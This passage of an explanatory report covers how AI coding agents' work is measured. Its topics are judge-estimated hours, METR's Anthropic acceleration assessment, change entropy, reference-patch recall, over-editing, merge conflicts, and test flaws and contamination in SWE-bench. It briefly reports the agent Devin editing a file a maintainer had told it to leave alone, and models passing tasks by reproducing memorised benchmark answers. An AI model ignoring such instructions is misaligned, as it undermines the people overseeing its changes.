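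The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose accordingly. METR warns that the order can reverse when they don't. The developers in its 2025 trial clearly did not know how much AI helped them.

### Asking AI judges how long the work would have taken

Another alternative to line counts is to estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. People are slow at this and often disagree, so METR and the research group Epoch AI have used language models to make the estimates.

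METR tested the idea on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A model summarised each long transcript but kept the code changes, and a second model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the output. METR instructed the second model to count no time for failed requests or for setting up the agents. It then divided the estimate by the time the person was active, counted in ten-minute windows that contained at least one typed message. This ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

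METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and were usually longer. The logarithms of the two sets had a correlation of 0.83, so the judge's estimates distinguished short jobs from long ones well. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from one organisation, and the human estimates are guesses about work that nobody did by hand.

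In the same research, the number of changed lines that one staff member committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimates of effort over one month. Adding the number of issues explained little more. The rest of the variation comes from other things, including code that the person never committed and work that was committed on a different day.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each estimated how long one experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to reproduce each change without AI. They based their estimates on the title, the description, the line counts for each file, the commit messages and a sample of the diff. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates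 and spread the hours evenly over the days on which the pull request's author had made commits.

For the 41 contributors with write access to the repository, it then counted the days on which one person's merged work would have taken at least 12 or 24 hours unaided.

| Quarter | Days of work observed | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
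| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise since the end of 2025 is much larger than the statistical error. Longer working hours also could not easily explain it, since no one can do 24 hours of unaided work in a normal day.

The judges agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but much less on how big the changes were. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were all 2.5 times too high, a day scored at the 24-hour line would represent less than ten hours of unaided work. The trend is more reliable than the absolute level, provided that the error has stayed about the same over time.

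Close agreement among the three models also doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Epoch AI points out that METR's check doesn't transfer directly, because Epoch's judges read diffs rather than full transcripts. On 20 randomly chosen pull requests, letting the models reason for longer changed the median estimate by about 10%, and giving them tools and the whole diff made almost no further difference. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

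Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound on the time that AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built something simpler or left a change out rather than spend 30 hours reproducing it exactly. In METR's terms, the judges measure new tasks. Among the eight pull requests in METR's check, 3.5 were work that the staff member wouldn't have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. Longer code can also inflate the figure, because Epoch AI's judges estimate the time needed to produce the exact merged change, including any lines a person would not have written.

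### Hours for the three changes

The table uses invented hours for the renaming, the bug fix and the new feature to show how this measure differs from a line count. One judge gives the estimates in the third column, and another gives 2.5 times as many hours for each task. The last column shows the hours the engineers spent working with an agent.

| Change | Changed lines | Lower judge | Higher judge | Time with an agent |
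|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename a function | 1,200 | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 0.25 hours |
| B: fix a concurrency bug | 40 | 16 hours | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| C: add a feature | 320 | 10 hours | 25 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 1,560 | 27 hours | 67.5 hours | 9.25 hours |

Both judges rank the changes B, C, A, the reverse of their order by changed lines. Epoch AI instructs its judges to make this correction, warning that a 500-line mechanical rename is quick, while 60 lines of subtle concurrency code can take a day. But a judge that sees only B's 40-line diff has to guess how long finding the fault would have taken. A transcript would at least show the agent's search.

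Dividing the totals gives a time saving of 2.9 times with one judge and 7.3 with the other, for the same work. If the team would never have built feature C by hand, leaving it out reduces the lower figure to 2.1. The hours also don't measure the value of the result, which for B depends on how much harm the bug was doing.

### What METR used to assess Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, which gave them access to far more than a published line count. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

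The main public measure behind this estimate is AECI, which assesses models rather than code. It is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

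METR also saw a good deal of internal material, including training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A list from METR, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), adds metrics on the stages of training, forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. Line counts are not on that list, although the speed-up analyses could include them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not most of the evidence METR found most informative.

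METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is even harder to check. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a different input.

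Doubling what each researcher does also doesn't double the pace of progress, because progress depends on compute as well as labour. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa used this to reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall progress.

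Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's finding and reached a much higher figure. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She first allowed for the part of progress that comes from larger training runs, then assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, which gives an uplift of four to nine. She raised this to roughly ten because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, but it was for the second quarter of 2026 and covered only help with code. Cotra's and Kwa's estimates could both be roughly right if AI's help grew quickly over the summer and extended well beyond coding.

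## Spread of edits across files

A line count doesn't show how edits are spread across a project. Rewriting 300 lines in one file and changing five lines in each of 60 files give the same total, but the second change affects far more of the project.

### Four measures of spread

A file with one changed line adds as much to the number of files changed as a file with 500. Counting the directories or modules (groups of files that do one job) that a change touches shows whether it affects more than one part of the project. Ten changed files in one directory may all belong to the same feature, while a change to one login file and one billing file affects separate parts of the product.

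Neither count depends on how many lines changed in each file. The share of changed lines in the most heavily edited file does, but it doesn't show how the rest are distributed. If half the changed lines are in one file, the other half could be in one more file or in 50.

Change entropy takes every file into account. If p_i is file i's share of the changed lines, then

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

H is measured in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which file a randomly chosen changed line is in. H is zero when one file contains all the changes, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when the changes are split equally among n files.

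In the invented example, the renaming (A) changes 20 lines in each of 60 files, so H = log₂ 60, or 5.91 bits. The bug fix (B) is in one file, which gives 0 bits. The new feature (C) changes 160, 80, 40, 20 and 20 lines in its five files. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/16 × 4) + (1/16 × 4) = 1.875 bits

| Change | Files | Largest file's share | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Effective files (2^H) |
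|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename a function | 60 | 1.7% | 5.91 | 1 | 60 |
| B: fix a concurrency bug | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: add a feature | 5 | 50% | 1.875 | 0.81 | 3.7 |

Maximum entropy rises with the number of files, n, so analysts often normalise entropy by dividing it by log₂ n. For a single file this gives zero divided by zero, which the table reports as 0. Normalised entropy measures only how evenly the lines are distributed, so a change of ten lines in each of two files scores 1, the same as the renaming across 60 files. The value 2^H is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally edited files that would have the same entropy.

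Generated files distort entropy as well as line counts. If C also changes 1,000 lines in a lock file, it touches six files instead of five, but its entropy falls from 1.875 to 1.25 bits because most of the changed lines are now in that file. All four measures also depend on how a project divides its code. The same feature may need edits to two files in a project with long files and to ten in a project with short ones.

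People use the spread of edits across files as a proxy for the risk that a change breaks something, the difficulty of a task, or the amount of work done. Evidence that spread is a good proxy for one of these is not evidence that it is a good proxy for the others.

### Spread as risk

The formula for entropy comes from Claude Shannon's work on information in the 1940s. Ahmed Hassan applied it to software in *Predicting faults using the complexity of code changes* (2009). He calculated the entropy of all the edits a project received in a given period, reasoning that developers find it harder to keep track of a system when changes are scattered across it. In six large open-source projects, his measures predicted later faults better than the number of earlier changes or earlier faults did. Kamei and colleagues later used the entropy of individual changes, among other measures, to predict which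 changes would introduce defects.

Entropy is therefore a somewhat valid warning sign, at least for code that people wrote. It doesn't measure whether a change was useful, and it can be misleading about risk in particular cases. Change A has by far the highest entropy of the three, but an editing tool can do the renaming reliably, and in many languages the compiler would catch a missed call. Change B has zero entropy, but a mistake in a concurrency fix can stay hidden for months.

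It is unclear whether the link holds for agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about agents in general, but it doesn't establish whether their wide changes are riskier than narrow ones.

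### Spread as task difficulty

Benchmark designers measure the size of a task by its reference patch, the human change that originally solved it. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks taken from GitHub issues, modify a single file. Agents now solve most of these tasks, so newer benchmarks use tasks that require changes to more files.

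*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes edits of ten lines or fewer and reports an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Two later papers report larger edits for the same benchmark. *SWE-Journey* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long tasks with several rounds of requests, recounts the changed lines in all the public reference patches, excluding tests. It reports 170 lines in 5.07 files for SWE-Bench Pro and 14 lines in 1.25 files for SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports 361 lines in 5.44 files for 25 selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The largest of the three line counts for SWE-Bench Pro is more than three times the smallest, but the largest file count is only about a third higher than the smallest.

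Scale AI's SWE Atlas includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference patches for these tasks change twice as many files and over twice as many lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI's announcement, *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026), gives the ratio for files as 1.7. A typical refactoring task involves between seven and ten files, depending on which ratio is used and how the files in SWE-Bench Pro are counted.

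A few tasks with edits to very many files raise these averages considerably. The 21,336 tasks in *SWE-rebench* (2025) involve a mean of 3.46 files, although three quarters involve four or fewer. The mean number of added lines, about 97, is higher than the 75th percentile of 76.

Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that involve more files. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on 2,110 tasks in four programming languages. The table gives the results for the best agent, Aider running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

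| Files in the reference patch | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,085 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 417 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 130 | 6.9% |
| 5 or more | 278 | 7.9% |

The fall levels off after three files. Rashid and colleagues also warn that nobody had checked the quality of the tests, so some of the fall may come from tests that accept too few solutions. Deng and colleagues found a sharp fall with newer models too. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of the tasks that involved over ten files, but there were only 20 to 30 such tasks, and some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are flawed.

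More recently, Shi and colleagues tested models on 170 refactoring tasks, which average 11.5 files and 261.6 lines. The best model solved 41.2%. Failed attempts consistently changed fewer files than the reference patch and took more rounds of interaction, which the researchers attribute mainly to incomplete coordination across files. Such success rates go out of date quickly. Siegel reports that successive Claude Opus models improved from under 20% to about 45% on SWE Atlas refactoring in eight months.

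Even so, the tasks with the most widely spread edits are not always the hardest. Raghavendra and colleagues found that success fell as reference patches grew longer, then rose slightly for patches over 571 lines, where many tasks were mass renames. One task in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, from NASA's flight software, touches 244 files but changes only 1,105 lines, about 4.5 per file. In SWE-PolyBench, the three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did better on Java than on TypeScript, although the Java patches changed nearly five times as many functions and classes on average.

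### Spread as evidence of work

File count is an even weaker measure of work done. By that measure, the renaming is 60 times the work of the bug fix. An agent can also put the same 320 lines of a new feature into five files or 15, and either choice may be good or bad design.

Agents may make wide edits more often than people do for some kinds of work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. In 46% of them, the agent revised a group of related files together. An earlier study of performance fixes made by people found this in 27% of cases, but it covered different projects and drew its cases from issue reports, so the gap may not be due to the agents. The wider fixes were not necessarily more valuable. If two fixes give the same speed-up, the one in a single file is usually preferable because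 it leaves less to review and maintain.

### Comparing an agent's files with the reference patch

Some benchmarks check whether an agent edited the right places. Recall is the share of the reference patch's files that the agent also edited. Precision is the share of the agent's edited files that are in the reference patch.

Suppose the reference patch for feature C edits five files, and an agent edits four of those and two others. The agent's recall is 4/5 (80%) and its precision is 4/6 (67%). An agent could reach 100% recall by editing every file in the project, but its precision would be close to zero, so reports need to include both numbers.

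Rashid and colleagues apply the same idea to smaller pieces of code. They parse each changed file into a tree of its modules, classes and functions, then compare the innermost ones changed by the agent with those changed by the reference patch. If the two change different functions in the same file, recall is 100% for files and 0% for functions.

Finding the right files is only part of solving a task. An agent called Agentless edited the right files more often than any other agent on Python tasks in SWE-PolyBench, with 60.9% recall and 77.6% precision. It solved 20.1% of those tasks, while two agents with lower file-finding scores each solved 24.1%.

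File-level precision and recall penalise valid solutions that edit different files from the reference patch. Suppose two parts of a program sometimes update the same counter at once. The reference patch adds a lock in the file that defines the counter, while an agent changes only another file so that the two parts take turns. Both changes fix the bug, but the agent's precision and recall are both zero.

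Working solutions often differ a good deal from the reference in their text. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the lines added by successful refactorings with those added by the reference patches, dividing the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines across both. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test-writing tasks, it was only about 0.1.

Recall is most informative for refactoring, because every place that uses the old code usually has to change. SWE Atlas reports how often an agent edits every file in the reference patch, so editing nine files out of ten counts as a miss. Siegel writes that success correlates strongly with covering the files that needed changing, and lists missed call sites (places that still use the old code) among the common failures. Low recall on a refactoring task is therefore a good reason to look for unfinished work,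 but on a bug fix it may only mean that the agent found another solution.

### Edits the task did not need

An agent can also edit more than the task requires. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a maintainer telling the agent Devin not to edit a certain file. Devin's next revision still contained changes to the file, and the maintainer had to ask again before merging.

Patch size is a poor guide to how common unneeded edits are. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) replayed 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models. They split each final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They then graded the developers' own patches the same way.

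On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which reviewers may welcome. Outside test files, the agents changed 1.09 times as many lines. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages, about 20% of the agents' code blocks and 21% of the developers' were unneeded. More than half of the agents' extra edits on DeepSWE were code.

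The comparison on SWE-bench Verified depends on the definition of "needed". When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it matched how the developer's patch behaved, agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 behind. That definition favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard. These results probably show that agents do not write much more unneeded code than people on these tasks, but not that they write less.

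"Unneeded" here means only that the tests pass without the block. In further checks, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. Some of these blocks may handle real cases that the tests miss, and others may be unwanted side effects. Removing one block at a time can also overcount unneeded blocks. If an agent adds the same safety check in two places, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

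The amount of unneeded code varies between models that solve about the same share of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per solved task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which an agent was exploring or testing ideas. The agents wrote most of the others as part of the fix itself, which makes them hard to clean up afterwards. When asked to justify each part of their own patches, the models found only about a third of the unneeded code.

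The same experiment gives a rough idea of how often a comparison with the reference patch is unfair. Out of 14,591 code blocks in successful patches, 2,607 were outside every function that the developer had changed. A strict comparison would count all of these against the agent. But about 1,000 of them were needed, because the patch failed the tests when the researchers removed them.

### Conflicts between simultaneous changes

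Wide edits are also more likely to cause merge conflicts when many people and agents work on one project at once. Git can combine two changes automatically if they affect separate parts of the code. If they change the same lines, or one deletes a file that the other edits, Git reports a conflict and someone has to resolve it.

Changes that touch more files are more likely to overlap with other changes. Suppose a project has 600 files and each change touches a random selection of them. The bug fix touches one file and the new feature five, so the chance that they share a file is 5 in 600, or 0.8%. The chance that the renaming and the new feature share at least one file is 41%. Real edits cluster in popular files, which makes overlap more likely, but two changes can share a file without conflicting. The number of files is more useful than entropy for estimating the risk of conflict, because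 a single edited line can cause one.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merges for 107,026 unmerged pull requests by agents, and 27.67% conflicted with the main version. The conflict rate was about 10% for the smallest changes (median two lines) and nearly 30% for changes with a median of 25 lines. It levelled off at 32–33% for larger changes, then fell slightly for the largest. The paper groups changes by lines rather than files, so this is only indirect evidence about spread across files. The overall rate may also overstate how often agents' work conflicts, because the sample excludes every merged pull request and includes some that people had abandoned while the project kept changing.

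Changes that are open at the same time can also conflict. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. They took one such pair from each of 747 repositories and were able to test whether the two changes would merge for 716 of them. Pairs by the same agent conflicted 19.8% of the time and pairs by different agents 41.7%, although the second figure comes from only 115 pairs. In more than 40% of the conflicted files, either one change deleted the file and the other edited it, or both changes added different files under the same name.

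The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs, so at a rate of 19.8%, about nine pairs would conflict. Twenty form 190 pairs, of which about 38 would conflict. A project that divides its work well could have a much lower rate, since 19.8% is an average over projects that may not have coordinated their agents at all.

These figures leave out conflicts that Git cannot detect. If the renaming and the new feature are open at the same time, the feature may add a call to the function under its old name, in a file the renaming never touched. Git would merge both changes without warning, and the program would then fail to compile or would break when it reached that call.

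## Issues resolved, as judged by tests

The resolution rate is the share of issues for which an agent's change passes all the required tests. The usual way to measure it on a large scale is to give the agent old issues that people have already fixed, then run tests on the agent's version of the code. The resolution rate is a much more direct measure of whether a change works than line or file counts, which measure only its size and reach, but it is only as reliable as the tests.

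### How a past issue becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for many later benchmarks with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. A developer who edits the tests while fixing a bug has probably added one that checks the fix.

The researchers then ran the tests for each pull request twice, first with only its new tests added and then with the rest of its changes as well. They kept the pull request only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

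| Part of a task | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Starting version | The project as it was just before the fix, with about 3,000 files on average |
| Issue text | The original bug report or request, 195 words on average |
| Reference patch | The human fix, on average 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that fail on the starting version and pass once the reference patch is in place |
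| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests that pass both before and after the fix |

The agent receives only the starting version and the issue text. When it submits a patch, the grading software applies the patch to the starting version and runs both groups of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the agent fixed the problem, and the pass-to-pass tests check that it didn't break anything else. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. An agent's resolution rate is the percentage of issues it resolves. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

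This method leaves out a lot of ordinary work. The renaming in the invented example (change A) could never become a task, because it closes no issue and no test would go from failing to passing. The concurrency bug (change B) appears one time in a thousand, so a simple test for it would nearly always pass on the unfixed version. The new feature (change C) is the best fit, but it closes three issues. If the task's description came from only one of them, the tests would check for work nobody had asked the agent to do.

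### A wrong patch that passes and a correct one that fails

One SWE-bench task involves seaborn, a Python charting library. The task is to make PolyFit, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, handle missing data. The reference patch removes every pair in which either value is missing. An agent from IBM instead removed the missing values from each column separately and made the function raise an error if the columns then had different lengths.

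| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | missing | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |

With these values, the reference patch drops the fourth pair and fits a curve to the other six. The agent's patch keeps six x values and seven y values, so it stops with an error. It passed the original test because that test blanked out the same five rows in both columns, which kept them the same length. The benchmark therefore counted the issue as resolved.

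The opposite error occurs in a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The developer who made the change added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions that name. An agent could put the same logic in a function called `read_type` and produce correct diagrams, but the test file would fail to load and the benchmark would count the issue as unresolved.

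Both errors affect the resolution rate. If an agent truly solves a share s of the tasks, the tests fail a share r of correct patches, and they pass a share a of wrong ones, then

observed rate = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

Datacurve, which makes the DeepSWE benchmark, estimated these error rates for SWE-Bench Pro. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests passed 8.5% of wrong patches and failed 24% of correct ones. At those rates, an agent that actually solves 10% of tasks scores 15%, one that solves 50% scores 42%, and one that solves 90% scores 69%. The errors narrow the gap between agents by raising the scores of weak ones and lowering those of strong ones. Datacurve has an interest in making a rival benchmark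 look bad, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but other audits have also found many errors of both kinds.

### Adding tests to find wrong patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* also mentions that software environments were sometimes hard to set up reliably, which could make tests fail regardless of the agent's code. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

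Even expert reviewers find it hard to notice missing tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks. They ran the new tests on the reference patches and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had missed an error.

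One study found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, including 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for those 26 tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. For the tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Lite, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong.

The researchers also found a fault in the grading software, which reads test results from a log. If a test's entry spanned two lines, the software could record part of the test's description as its name and miss the real test. Correcting this changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in each benchmark. Together, the new tests and the corrected software exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

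The corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified with 55%, ahead of the devlo agent with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of the Amazon agent's passes and three of devlo's, leaving both at 53.6%.

Yu and colleagues checked only patches that had passed, so their method could only lower scores. The method also needs a passing patch to compare with the reference, so it could not examine tasks that no agent had solved, and the true number of weak tests is probably higher than they found.

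### Flaws and memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One such task came from a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues. The agent received only one of the issues, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

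OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. An agent that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit was also unlikely to find many tests that were too weak, because models tend to pass tasks with weak tests.

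A model can still pass a task with an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and many AI developers train models on those projects' code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`. The issue didn't specify this setting, but the model's written reasoning gave, from memory, the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

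OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to elicit memorized content. All three reproduced some original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and the exact fix when given little more than the task's identifier. Jimenez and colleagues had found little sign of such contamination in 2023, when most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of that year.

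Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse. A model that has memorized the answer has only a limited advantage on a fair task over one that can work it out, but when the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, memorization may be the only reliable way to pass. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting those scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

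### Why OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automated filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each of these in its original environment, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task.

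The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and divides the flaws into four main kinds.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests require details of the code that the task doesn't specify | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The description leaves out something the tests check and the agent can't reasonably infer | Lowers them |
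| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little of the requested behaviour, so incomplete fixes pass | Raises them |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers them |

Strict tests lower a strong agent's score more than a weak agent's, because more of the strong agent's patches are correct and could be wrongly rejected. Low coverage raises the weak agent's score more, so these flaws don't simply cancel out.

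Models can also pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common label was low coverage, so low coverage probably doesn't explain all of those passes. The model may have inferred some of the missing details from nearby code or reproduced them from its training data. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

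OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models. Issues and pull requests were written for people who could ask each other questions, so a description, a fix and its tests often don't form a self-contained exercise.

### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

A maintainer might reject a patch even if it passes fair and thorough tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 pull requests by agents. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

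Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided the acceptance rate for agents' patches by 0.68.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and the maintainers accept 24 of its patches. The unadjusted gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistent decisions.

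The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people, and that they never accept a bad one. It also depends on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap in the example between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. A substantial gap very likely remains, because it appeared in all three projects and was about as large when METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being ready.

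Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the issue at all despite passing the tests. The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

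METR emphasises that the agents had only one attempt. A human contributor whose pull request is rejected for bad style normally reads the comments and submits a better version, but these agents never saw the comments. The study therefore doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable code, and METR thinks better instructions could have solved many of the problems. The review was also unusual because maintainers had no automated checks to help them, and METR told them not to reject a patch for lacking tests, which favoured the agents. None of the models is current, so the gap may have changed a good deal.

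METR had tried a smaller comparison in August 2025, described in its *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests in full and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had documentation problems. The reviewers estimated that patches that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task. The agent may therefore have saved time, but these were rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

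### Issues that need no change

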